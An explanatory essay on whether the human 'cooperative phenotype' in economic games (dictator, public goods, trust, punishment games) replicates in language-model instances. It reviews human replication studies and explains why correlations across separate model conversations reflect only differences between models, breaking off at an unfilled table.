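# Does the human cooperative phenotype replicate when the units are language-model instances?

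## The games, the human claim and the question about language models

An economic game is a short exchange with fixed rules in which a player's choice affects what other people earn. Economists and psychologists use such games to measure cooperation, which here means giving something up so that someone else benefits. Participants usually play for real money, so they have to give some up to look generous. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported that people who give more in one of these games tend to give more in others, that this tendency lasts for months, and that it is unrelated to how willing the same people are to punish. They named it the cooperative phenotype. A phenotype is an observable characteristic of an organism, and the name does not imply a genetic cause. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, a later study of more than 7,000 people, acknowledges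 that experimental games cannot distinguish genetic causes from environmental ones.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play these games too. A researcher writes the rules into a prompt, asks for a decision and records the reply. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, did this with eight models and six games, choosing the games with the 2014 study in mind. The question is whether language models also have a cooperative phenotype.

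The human claim concerns differences between individuals, which are harder to define for language models. Someone who plays the dictator game today can play it again in three months, and the researcher can check whether the generous people are still generous. Anyone can start the same language model thousands of times, and each conversation begins with no memory of the others, so it isn't obvious what counts as an individual that gives more in one game and also in the next. Nobody seems to have run the full set of human games on language models and analysed the answers the way the 2014 study did. The evidence is therefore piecemeal, and different parts of it use different stand-ins for a person.

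### The rules

The general rules below follow *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a guide for researchers. Most of the numbers come from Li and Shirado, whose games start from 100 points.

In the dictator game, one player receives the 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. The partner cannot respond, so every point given is a loss to the giver, and someone who cares only about their own earnings gives nothing.

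The public goods game puts (in this version) four players in a group. Each has 100 points and decides how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, whether or not they paid in. Follow a single point: it becomes two points in the pot, each player gets half a point, and the contributor, who gave up one, has half of it back. In symbols, a player with endowment $e$ who contributes $g_i$ earns

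$$u_i = e - g_i + \frac{m}{N}\sum_j g_j$$

where $m$ is the multiplier, $N$ the size of the group, and the sum runs over everyone's contributions. The ratio $m/N$, here 2/4, is what each contributed unit returns to the person who contributed it. As long as $m$ lies between 1 and $N$, contributing makes the group richer and the contributor poorer. If all four pay in everything, they finish with 200 points each; if nobody does, they stay at 100. One free-rider among three full contributors walks off with 250, and the other three get 150.

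The prisoner's dilemma is the same conflict with two players and a yes-or-no choice. Each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who then receives 200. Both end with 200 if both give, and with 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with 0 and the keeper with 300, so keeping earns more whatever the other player does. Li and Shirado used this game instead of the trust game from the human set because its two players can move at the same time.

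In the trust game, a sender and a receiver start with the same endowment. The sender transfers any part of it, the experimenter multiplies the transfer (usually by three), and the receiver then returns as much as they like, or nothing. If both start with 100 points and the sender transfers 50, the receiver gets 150 and might return 75, which leaves the sender with 125 and the receiver with 175. The amount the sender transfers measures trusting, and the amount the receiver gives back measures returning.

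The remaining games are about punishment. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they split the points as proposed. If not, both get nothing. Researchers often ask responders for their minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share they would take. A responder whose minimum is 30 turns down an offer of 20, giving up 20 points to deprive the proposer of 80. A higher minimum means the responder is willing to give up more points to punish a stingy proposer.

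Second-party punishment lets the victim retaliate. In Li and Shirado's version, two players can each give the other 50 points, and the recipient gets double that amount. The model is told that it gave and its partner did not, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing. In third-party punishment, the player is a bystander. Participant B takes points from participant C, so that B gains 30 and C loses 50. The bystander can give up 6 points to remove B's gain, but C gets nothing back either way.

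Even the choice of 100 points may affect how a language model plays. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number does not change the strategic problem, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that it changed how often models cooperated, by amounts that depended on the model and the language of the prompt.

The cooperative games differ in what they test. Giving in the dictator game depends only on concern for the recipient, while a sender in the trust game also has to guess what the receiver will do. A generous but cynical person might give in the first and hold back in the second. McAuliffe et al. (2018) note that Peysakhovich and his co-authors themselves cautioned that their cooperation games are not interchangeable. Because of these differences, it was worth finding out whether the same people give in all of them.

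The question is also separate from how generous people are on average. In the meta-analyses that Thielmann and colleagues collect, people give away about 30% in the dictator game, contribute about 40% in public goods games and send about half in the trust game. A model could match all of these averages and still show no phenotype, because the phenotype is a tendency for the same individuals to give more across different games.

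### Correlation, factor and loading

Here is an invented table with five people, each of whom has played five games. All the figures are points.

| Person | Dictator: given | Public goods: contributed | Trust: sent | Ultimatum: minimum accepted | Second-party: paid to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 6 |
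| E | 50 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 4 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together along a straight line. The dictator column has a correlation of 0.79 with both public goods and trust, which have a correlation of 0.69 with each other. People who give more in one of these games tend to give more in the others, though B contributes more than A in the public goods game and sends less in the trust game. The two punishment columns, minimum accepted offer and amount paid to punish, have a correlation of 0.94. The punishment columns are almost uncorrelated with the three giving columns. The correlations are all 0 for the minimum accepted offer and between −0.08 and 0.16 for the amount paid to punish.

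Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for such a pattern. Each game has a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the game and the factor. In the table, a single factor behind the three giving games would need loadings of about 0.95 for the dictator game and 0.83 each for public goods and trust. The product of two games' loadings is the correlation between them, which is 0.79 for the dictator game with either of the others (0.95 × 0.83) and 0.69 for public goods with trust (0.83 × 0.83). The square of a loading is the share of a game's variation that the factor accounts for. For public goods this is about 69%, and the rest is peculiar to that game or noise. The punishment columns need a separate factor.

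In general notation, which *Assessing educational poverty* sets out for an unrelated subject, the model is

$$Y = \Lambda\xi + \varepsilon$$

with $Y$ the measured behaviours, $\xi$ the factors, $\Lambda$ the loadings and $\varepsilon$ whatever the factors leave unexplained. Five people are of course far too few for a real analysis. Note also that the calculation returns loadings and no names. "Cooperation" is the label that a researcher gives to a factor after seeing which games load on it, and another researcher could dispute the label without disputing a single number.

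### What goes in a row

Each row of that table represents one unit of analysis, in this case a person. For language models, the unit could be defined in several ways.

A model is one trained system, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, with fixed weights (the numbers set by training). An instance is one separate conversation with a model. Two instances of the same model can answer the same prompt differently because the software picks words partly at random. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token with probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature. When $T$ is close to zero, the software draws the highest-scoring token nearly every time, and higher values spread the choices out. Suppose that at temperature 1, 80% of instances pick "Option A" over "Option B", which is odds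 of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, and about 94% of instances pick A. At temperature 2 the odds are 2 to 1, and about 67% pick A. The experimenter's choice of temperature therefore partly determines how much instances differ from each other, and a study of people has no equivalent setting.

Each row of the data can be an instance or a model. To use instances, one could open five hundred conversations with GPT-4o, have each of them play every game, and treat each conversation as a participant. Whether a correlation across such rows can mean what it means across people is a separate statistical problem. To use models, one would average over many instances of each. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) state that they treat each model as an individual in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, where they gave questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality to 17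 models and ran each model five times to allow for randomness. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gives some support for this choice. Nine models took seven psychological instruments five times in both Chinese and English, and the repeats were similar enough to identify the model that produced them. However, this evidence comes from questionnaires, and a model that can be identified by its answers may not be consistent in its giving across games.

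A third option is to fill the rows with personas, which are descriptions in the prompt of who the model should act as, such as a retired nurse who distrusts strangers. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) gave questionnaires on life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and stress to a large population of instances with assigned personas. This method can produce any number of varied "participants", but the variation comes from the descriptions, and Jung and colleagues object that the results could depend on which descriptions the researcher chose. They left factor analysis out of their study because it needs a properly constructed sample of individuals and they consider it unclear how to construct one from language models. Finally, a row can hold a trained variant, which is a copy of a model that has been changed by further training.

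The design of an experiment can rule out some of these options. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials for each combination of model and game, with no link between trials of different games, so no instance in their data played every game. Testing whether generosity in one game goes with generosity in another therefore requires treating each model as a single row of data, which leaves eight rows.

### Three ways to read a match

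If someone filled such a table with language-model data and found the human pattern, with giving on one factor and punishing on another, the result would have at least three possible interpretations.

On the shared-dispositions reading, the models have something that works like the human trait, a general readiness to give something up for others, which influences their choices in every cooperative game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) comes close to this view. It attributes models' behaviour in public goods games to their "more fundamental strategic tendencies", because the patterns mostly held when the multiplier, the endowment and the price of punishment were varied in two of the models. If this reading is right, the correlations should hold under new wording and in games that no textbook describes. An intervention inside the model that makes it more generous in one game should also make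 it more generous in the others, without much changing its willingness to punish.

On the imitation reading, a model could reproduce the human pattern because it has learned from human text what people typically do, or what a generous character would do, in each game separately. That text includes research on these games and countless stories in which kind people behave kindly. (Li and Shirado hid from their models that a repeated game was repeated, because the models might have learned from such text that cooperation is advantageous there.) On this reading, the match should be best for famous games in their standard form and weaken as the games become disguised. Personas should match especially well, and perhaps be more consistent than real people, because a description such as "generous" implies what to write in every game.

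These two readings are hard to separate because a tendency that models learn from humans could still be a single general tendency. Li and Shirado suggest that models give readily because developers train them, with human feedback, towards prosocial values, and they compare this to the way children learn cooperative norms. Deciding between the readings requires knowing whether one thing inside the model drives its behaviour in all the games or many separately learned responses happen to correlate.

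On the incomparable-units reading, the human and model structures would match only by coincidence, because a correlation across instances, models or personas is a different quantity from a correlation across people. Sühr and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that researchers calibrate human tests on human populations, and they call it an "ontological error" to take a model's score on one as strong evidence of a human-like trait. If this reading is right, the factors should change with the units, so that instances of one model show one structure, a set of models another and personas a third. Much of the apparent structure should also come from something other than the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, attribute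 81–90% of the variation between 56 models on personality and risk-preference measures to a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of content. The figure for people is 9–16%.

A bias toward one option label could affect the results of the games. In the prompts that Li and Shirado print, "Option A" is the cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and the punishing choice in both second-party and third-party punishment. A model that simply tended to choose A would therefore appear to cooperate and punish. Swapping the labels would reveal the bias, because this model would stop cooperating, while one with a real disposition to cooperate would continue.

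## What experiments with people found

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand published their study in *Nature Communications* in 2014. They recruited 576 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person made eight one-shot decisions, meaning that players did not expect to meet the same partner again and so had nothing to gain from a good reputation. Four decisions measured cooperation: giving in the dictator game, contributing in the public goods game, and sending and returning in the trust game. Three measured punishment: the minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game and the amounts people paid to punish others, once as a victim and once as a bystander. The eighth was a bid in an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the highest bidder wins the prize.

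The average correlation was 0.41 among the cooperation decisions and 0.23 among the punishment decisions. A factor analysis put the cooperation decisions on one factor and the punishment decisions on another. Four games with loadings of about 0.64 each would produce an average correlation of 0.41. The factor would then account for about 41% of the variation in a typical cooperation decision, and the rest would be specific to the game or noise.

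Peysakhovich and his co-authors also gave 497 people a chance to provide real help outside the games, and those who had cooperated more in the games helped more. Another 345 people played again after an average of 124 days, and the correlation between their earlier and later cooperation was 0.36.

These results give four criteria for a replication, whether the players are people or language models:

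- Cooperation decisions correlate: whoever gives more in one game tends to give more in the others.
- Punishment stands apart: the punishment decisions correlate with each other but hardly at all with giving.
- The pattern lasts: the same individuals are still the generous ones months later.
- It predicts helping outside the games.

Researchers have since tested all four on people. The evidence is good for correlated cooperation, fairly good for separate punishment, and weaker for the other two.

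### Whether generous players are generous in every game

The closest replication of the 2014 study comes from New Zealand. In *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, Claessens, Sibley and colleagues (2023) had 991 adults from a long-running national survey play the games online, in real time, for an average bonus of about 25 New Zealand dollars. They kept seven of the eight original decisions and replaced the auction with two versions of the stag hunt, a game in which everyone gains if all players contribute, but contributions are lost if anyone holds back. Before collecting data, they registered their prediction that cooperation and punishment would form separate factors. Most pairs of cooperation decisions had significant positive correlations, as in 2014, but these ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and even the strongest was below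 the 2014 average.

Claessens and colleagues summarised the correlations using principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Two components, one for cooperation and one for punishment, accounted for 44% of the variance in the seven original decisions. Any two components would account for about 29% (two sevenths) if the decisions were unrelated, so the correlations between them add about 15 percentage points.

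*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* covers more people, over 7,000 in four countries, but fewer games. The total is a little misleading because most of the Norwegians played only some of the games. The correlation between giving in the dictator game and contributing in the public goods game was 0.22 among the 605 Norwegians who played both, 0.31 among 582 Americans, 0.12 among 199 Swedes and 0.13 among 320 Austrians. The Swedish correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the Austrian one is statistically significant only without a correction for multiple tests. The Norwegian players had little at stake, because the researchers drew only two people from the whole sample to play the dictator game for real money.

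The prisoner's dilemma correlated more weakly with other games. In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, its correlation was 0.05 with the dictator game, 0.13 with the public goods game and 0.12 with a second version of the dictator game. This is partly because a yes-or-no choice carries less information than an amount, but that probably doesn't explain all of the weakness. The weak correlations matter for the language-model evidence because Li and Shirado used the prisoner's dilemma in place of the trust game.

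The broadest set of games comes from a German laboratory. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* (Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues, 2017) analysed twelve measures, eight of them cooperative. Besides the four from 2014, these were donations to charity, offers in the ultimatum game, restraint in taking from a shared resource, and helping another player in a computer game. All eight loaded between 0.42 and 0.60 on one factor and close to zero on the other. Together the two factors accounted for 33% of the variance. This result is slightly tidier than the raw data because the researchers dropped three of their original fifteen measures. One was a stag hunt, which loaded on neither factor, and the other two were games whose loadings differed between the experimental groups. *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* (Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann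 and colleagues, 2021) used the same twelve measures in a later experiment and again found two factors, accounting for 31% of the variance.

Two more studies measured how strongly people's decisions correlate across games. In *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) had 276 people in Miami make six decisions in the dictator game and six in each role of the trust game. People's first decisions in the dictator game and in each trust game role had an average correlation of 0.37. The paper also discusses a 2015 study by Haesevoets, Folmer and Van Hiel, which found an average correlation of 0.22 across seven games.

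| Study | Cooperation decisions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand | four | 0.41 on average |
| McAuliffe and colleagues | three, first round of each | 0.37 on average |
| *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, United States | dictator and public goods | 0.31 |
| The same, Norway | dictator and public goods | 0.22 |
| The same, Sweden and Austria | dictator and public goods | 0.12 and 0.13 |
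| Claessens and colleagues (2023) | four, plus a stag hunt | 0.08 to 0.29 for most pairs |
| Chierchia and colleagues (2017) | eight | about 0.26 on average, calculated from the loadings |
| Chierchia and colleagues (2021) | eight | about 0.23 on average, calculated from the loadings |
| Haesevoets, Folmer and Van Hiel | seven games | 0.22 on average |

The correlations are positive in every study and highest in the original. The three American samples have the highest estimates, which could reflect the country, the way the researchers paid people or the particular set of games. Nobody has varied these one at a time. For a new study, a correlation near 0.25 seems a better guess than 0.41.

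### Whether punishment is separate

The German experiments provide the clearest evidence on how cooperation and punishment are related. Chierchia and colleagues first let the two factors correlate freely and found a correlation below 0.04. The loadings on the punishment factor were 0.84 for punishing as a victim, 0.74 for punishing as a bystander, 0.59 for rejecting offers in the ultimatum game and 0.44 for rejecting offers in the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share, but the proposer keeps theirs. None of the four measures had a loading above 0.1 on the cooperation factor. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the factors was −0.1.

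These experiments also tried to change people's behaviour, which is a stronger test than observing correlations. In 2017 the researchers told some participants that they would soon spend ten minutes with a group of puppies, supposedly to help train therapy dogs. They told others that they would lead a group project and evaluate their subordinates, while a control group expected to read a passage of text. Then everyone played the games. The people expecting puppies had higher cooperation scores than the control group, by roughly half a standard deviation. Those expecting to lead punished more than those expecting puppies, but neither group's punishment scores differed significantly from the control group's.

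In the 2021 experiment, Chierchia and colleagues frightened some people with the prospect of a simulated job interview and angered others with unfair criticism of an essay. The frightened participants cooperated more than the angry ones, but there was no significant effect on punishment. The two experiments suggest that a brief intervention can change cooperation across many games without much change in punishment, although samples of this size could have missed an effect.

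The Norwegian evidence that punishment is separate from cooperation is weaker than it looks. Punishing had correlations of about 0.04 with all three standard cooperation games, but one of these correlations is based on only 95 people. Punishing also cost the punisher nothing, so the measure misses the willingness to pay that defines punishment in the other studies. Punishing did correlate with sharing in the dictator game immediately before it, at 0.27. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* suggests that people who intend to punish the stingiest player may expect others to do the same, and so share more to protect themselves.

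In New Zealand, the punishment decisions correlated with one another at 0.11 to 0.49, and their correlations with cooperation were mostly insignificant or negative. That fits the 2014 result, although the negative correlations suggest that punishment and cooperation may not be entirely unrelated. *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* reports a clearer exception in children. In its factor analysis of 19 decisions, accepting low offers in the ultimatum game loaded on the same factor as donating in the dictator game and contributing to a public good, so children who rejected low offers tended to be less generous. In the German adults, rejecting offers had a loading of only −0.05 on cooperation.

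It is also somewhat unclear what the punishment factor measures. Peysakhovich and his co-authors called it norm-enforcing punishment, which suggests that people punish to uphold a rule. Claessens and colleagues think punishers may mainly want to end up ahead of the other player. In a one-shot game with strangers, giving up 1 point to remove 5 from another player improves the punisher's relative position whatever that player did. Claessens and colleagues also found that people who favour hierarchy between groups punished both cooperators and defectors more, which is hard to reconcile with enforcing a norm of cooperation.

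### Whether the pattern lasts

The Norwegians played in two waves about four months apart, so their results can be compared with the 2014 retest. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* uses first-wave choices to identify defectors, who gave nothing in either the dictator game or the public goods game, and super-cooperators, who gave everything in both. In the second wave, the Norwegian defectors cooperated at a rate of about 30% and the super-cooperators at about 60%, compared with 21% and about 60% in the 2014 data. The gap between the extreme groups shrank from 100 percentage points to between 30 and 40. If differences between people persist with a correlation of 0.36, we would expect a gap of about that size.

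The paper also gives each person a stability score,

$$S_i = 1 - |\bar{y}_{2i} - \bar{y}_{1i}|$$

where $\bar{y}_{1i}$ and $\bar{y}_{2i}$ are the person's average cooperation in the two waves, on a scale from 0 to 1. It classes scores above 0.67 as high stability, which covers 70.8% of people in the two countries, and scores below 0.33 as low, which covers 7.5%. These percentages are less impressive than they sound. Suppose everyone had picked a number between 0 and 1 at random in each wave. About 55% would still have had a high score and 11% a low one, and the high group would be larger still if the random numbers clustered near the middle. Nor does it help that average cooperation hardly changed between the waves, since an average can stay the same while the generous and the selfish swap places.

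In the Norwegian data, giving in the first-wave dictator game correlated at 0.25 with giving in the second-wave version, which added a chance to punish. Contributions to the first-wave public goods game correlated with that second-wave giving almost as strongly, at 0.24. People's past behaviour in a different game thus predicted their giving about as well as their past behaviour in nearly the same game. If a habit of playing the dictator game a certain way had lasted, the first correlation should have been clearly higher. The added threat of punishment could have weakened it, but the result is what one would expect if a general tendency persists.

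Over shorter periods, behaviour in the same game is much more consistent. McAuliffe and colleagues had 200 of the Miami participants return at least a week later, and found correlations between sessions of 0.60 to 0.71 for each task. Their participants made several decisions per game, and averaging over decisions removes noise, so the shorter interval doesn't explain all of the difference from the Norwegian figures. People largely kept their rank, but average generosity fell. Dictators gave 36% of their endowment in the first session and 29% in the second, and donations to charity dropped from 54% of earnings to 38%, while the amount people sent in the trust game stayed at about half.

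The puppy experiment shows a limit to this stability. If the prospect of ten minutes with puppies can raise cooperation by half a standard deviation, a single measurement mixes a lasting disposition with a passing mood. Chierchia and colleagues take their result as evidence against stable preferences that ignore context. They are right about preferences that never change, but the phenotype only requires that people who cooperate more than others tend to keep doing so. Their 2021 experiment found effects of both disposition and emotion. People classed as prosocial by a separate questionnaire cooperated more than those classed as selfish. Fear and anger had different effects on the selfish group, where frightened people cooperated about as much as prosocial people did. The emotions made no significant difference in the prosocial group.

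### Whether it predicts helping outside the games

This criterion has the weakest support. Even in the 2014 study, the smallest significant correlation between game play and real-world cooperation was 0.15. Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022) used that figure to plan their sample size in *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*. People who cooperated more in the 2014 games also tended to endorse cooperative values more, but they did not tend to report more cooperative behaviour in the past.

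Claessens and colleagues matched the games of 897 New Zealanders to their survey answers. The cooperation factor had a correlation of 0.10 with self-reported sacrifices to protect the environment, measured by a single survey question, and 0.16 with belief in climate change. The 2023 analysis found similar small correlations with support for income redistribution and welfare payments, but the two sets of results aren't independent because the games come from the same sessions in 2019.

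The most thorough test is the one in Miami. McAuliffe and colleagues reasoned that a generous player might also describe themselves as generous simply to look good in front of researchers. They therefore asked friends, relatives and partners as well, and 587 of them filled in questionnaires about the participants. Taken one at a time, the games predicted little. Giving in the dictator game had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.04 with altruism as rated by others and by the players themselves. The researchers then isolated the variance that the games had in common and used this general factor as the predictor:

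| Trait and who rated it | General factor, first session | General factor, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, self | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Altruism, others | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Trust, self | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust, others | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, self | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, others | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In the first session, every correlation was significant except the one with self-rated trustworthiness. In the second session, only the correlation with trustworthiness as rated by others was significant, and it disappeared when the researchers added the parts specific to each game.

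McAuliffe and his co-authors suspect that the participants learned something between the sessions. In daily life, a habit of cooperating protects one's reputation. It doesn't in an anonymous laboratory game, and people who have played once may have noticed. Their choices in the second session would then depend less on the everyday habit that friends and relatives observe. The averages fit this explanation, since giving and returning fell but trusting, which can still pay off, did not. Mood on the day of the first session can't explain the result, because the friends and relatives filled in their questionnaires after both sessions.

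The second session may also have been too small. With 200 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and several of its figures are not significantly lower than those from the first session. The drop for self-rated trust is significant, though, so sample size is unlikely to be the full explanation. If the explanation in terms of experience is right, the games predict other behaviour best among people who are unfamiliar with them. That condition is hard to meet with language models, which have learned from text about these games.

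Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, combined data from 22 studies and also found a link between people's decisions in games and their own accounts of how they behave. The link was strongest for giving help and weakest for punishing peers, so the punishment factor may have even less to do with ordinary life than the cooperation factor.

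### One trait, several tendencies or a few types

Haesevoets, Folmer and Van Hiel concluded from their seven games that dispositions have little effect on behaviour. The average correlation between games was 0.22, which they argued means that behaviour in one game explains less than 5% of the variance in another (0.22² = 0.048). They also needed two factors, correlated at 0.45, to describe the games.

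McAuliffe and colleagues reply that the correlation should not be squared. Squaring gives the share of variance in one game that another game can predict, but the question is how much a common cause contributes to both. If two games load equally on that cause, their correlation already equals the share of each game's variance that the cause explains, so a correlation of 0.22 means 22%. The reply is correct if there is a single common cause, but that is the point in dispute. The correlations are therefore compatible with a substantial trait but do not establish one.

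They add that a broad trait should produce modest correlations, because a good measure of it samples varied behaviours. A common recommendation in psychology is an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.20. Their own correlations were much higher, averaging 0.51 across all 18 decisions. This worried them, since games that all involve windfall money, anonymous strangers and no future contact might correlate because of those shared features.

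Their statistical objection concerns the number of factors. A single factor fitted the Miami data badly. On a standard measure of misfit, where researchers usually want values below about 0.06, it scored 0.163. Three factors, one for each kind of decision, scored 0.034. But the three factors had strong correlations with one another, 0.53 to 0.63, which led the researchers to a bifactor model. In this model the amount $y_{jk}$ that a person transfers in round $j$ of game $k$ is

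$$y_{jk} = \lambda_{jk} G + \gamma_{jk} S_k + \varepsilon_{jk}$$

where $G$ is a general factor common to all the games, $S_k$ is a factor specific to game $k$, and $\varepsilon_{jk}$ is noise. One game has to serve as the reference and has no specific factor, and the researchers chose returning in the trust game. The bifactor model fits exactly as well as the three separate factors do, because it is the same model written in another form. Good fit therefore cannot show that $G$ is real. The support for $G$ comes from the friends' and relatives' ratings, which is why the failure in the second session matters so much.

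None of this contradicts Peysakhovich and his co-authors, who were cautious about treating the games as interchangeable and made a limited claim. They wrote that a general trait contributes substantially to behavior in all the games, while preferences for reciprocity, equality or efficiency and expectations about other players also influence behavior in some of them. This describes a bifactor model. But they had only one round of each game, so they could not estimate the specific factors or separate a general trait from noise and the effects of each particular game. McAuliffe and his co-authors used more rounds and found both a general factor and large specific factors.

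Other research studies narrower tendencies rather than one broad trait. *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* tests several, such as unconditional concern for others and self-regulation, each in the situations where it should matter most. Unconditional concern explained 1.7% of the variance in the trust game and 0.7% in the public goods game. So far, splitting the trait into parts has not made game choices much easier to predict from questionnaires.

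Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, sorted people into a small set of behavioural types based on how they played two-player games, whereas Peysakhovich and his co-authors had placed everyone along a single dimension. Both groups accept that individuals are consistent, but they disagree about how individuals differ, which is hard to settle with correlations. If half of a population gave 10 points in every game and the other half gave 50, the games would correlate perfectly and a factor analysis would return one strong factor, even though there were only two kinds of people. Distinguishing types from a continuous range would require checking whether people's scores cluster. Types can also differ in ways that no single dimension captures. For example, some people might cooperate only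 when they expect the other player to, and others only when cooperating is safe.

If human cooperativeness is a dimension, a study of language models could compare each unit's rank across games. If people instead fall into types, the study could check whether the units fall into the same groups, which correlations between games alone would not show.

### How strong the benchmark is

The correlation between people's cooperation in different games is consistently positive but modest. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% probability at the usual significance level takes about 125 people, compared with about 45 for the original 0.41. Detecting a correlation of 0.15 between cooperation in the games and helping outside them takes nearly 350 people. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* had 176 participants in ten situations, and a correlation had to be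 above 0.15 to count as significant. A small study of any kind of player could easily miss the human pattern.

The modest size also means that one decision is a poor measure of a person. If four cooperation decisions have an average correlation of 0.25, the standard formula for the reliability of their average gives

$$\frac{4 \times 0.25}{1 + 3 \times 0.25} \approx 0.57$$

on a scale where 1 would mean no noise at all. With the original 0.41 the result is about 0.74. Repeating each game, as in Miami, reduces the noise further, but it also gives people the experience that seems to weaken the link with their everyday behaviour.

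A replication can miss the benchmark by being either too consistent or not consistent enough. If a set of language models produced correlations of 0.9 between all the cooperation games, they would meet the first criterion as stated but would not resemble people, whose behavior depends mostly on the particular game, their mood that day and their guesses about the other player. Similarly, a strong negative correlation between punishment and giving would differ from the human structure, even though the table would show two clear groups of games.

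## What correlations between instances can mean in theory

The obvious way to copy the human studies is to give each instance one row in the data. For example, 100 instances of GPT-4o play the prisoner's dilemma, 100 play the public goods game, and the researcher calculates the correlation between the two columns of answers. If every game takes place in its own conversation, the correlation will be close to zero however cooperative GPT-4o is. Mixing in instances of other models can produce a strong correlation, but it comes entirely from differences between the models. Both results follow from how the software generates replies.

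### One model in separate conversations

Let $X_{ik}$ be the score of instance $i$ in game $k$. In a yes-or-no game, the score is 1 for cooperating and 0 for not cooperating. Then

$$X_{ik} = \mu_k + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the model's average in that game over endless repetitions, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the amount by which this instance happened to differ from it. The average has no subscript for the instance, because all the instances have the same weights and receive the same prompt at the same temperature. Only $\varepsilon_{ik}$ varies from row to row, and it comes from the random draws of tokens in that one conversation. The draws in a public goods conversation do not depend on the draws in a prisoner's dilemma conversation. For any two different games $j$ and $k$, therefore,

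$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_{ij}, X_{ik}) = \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_{ij}, \varepsilon_{ik}) = 0$$

Covariance measures how two columns vary together. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so its expected value is also zero.

In a table of people, two scores share a row because the same person produced both. In a table of model runs, only the researcher's numbering connects the seventeenth run of the prisoner's dilemma with the seventeenth run of the public goods game. In Li and Shirado's data, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 runs of the prisoner's dilemma and 96 of 100 runs of the public goods game, so one column has five defections and the other has four. If someone pairs the runs at random, there is an 81% chance that no row contains two defections, which gives a correlation of −0.05, and an 18% chance that exactly one row does, which gives 0.19. Sorting both columns first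 gives 0.89. All of these tables contain the same data, and the average correlation over every possible pairing is exactly zero.

Correlations in a real sample will rarely be exactly zero. With 100 rows, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.2 about once in twenty tries. Seven games have 21 pairs, so about one pair would look statistically significant. A factor analysis program would also return loadings for such a table, and we would need a second batch of runs to find out that they were noise.

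The result requires separate conversations, a fixed prompt and independent random draws. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 for each answer and picks "Option A", the cooperative choice in both games, when the number is below the model's probability of picking it. If the researcher reuses the same number for both of an instance's games, an instance with a number below 0.95 cooperates in both, and one with a number above 0.96 defects in both. The shared number again produces a correlation of 0.89. Replies usually contain many tokens, which would weaken the effect, but the effect is still a reason not to reuse random seeds across games.

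GPT-4o is still cooperative, since it cooperated in almost every run of both games. The correlation is zero because its instances do not differ from one another in how cooperative they are. Raising the temperature would make the answers more varied but leave the correlation at zero, because the added variation would also be independent from one conversation to the next.

### Instances of several models

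A pooled sample needs another subscript. If $m$ is the model that an instance belongs to, its score is $\mu_{mk} + \varepsilon_{mik}$, and the averages now differ between rows. The covariance between two games splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k \mid M)\big]}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\mu_{Mj}, \mu_{Mk})}_{\text{between models}}$$

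The within-model part is the average of the covariances inside each model. These covariances are all zero if the games take place in separate conversations, so only the between-model part remains. Within-model variance still brings the correlation closer to zero, because it adds to the spread of each column and the correlation divides by that spread.

Two of the models that Li and Shirado compared illustrate this. The first two columns of numbers show how often each model cooperated or punished. The correlations below are calculated from those rates and do not appear in their paper.

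| Game | GPT-4o | o1 | Average of the two | Variance of the 200 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
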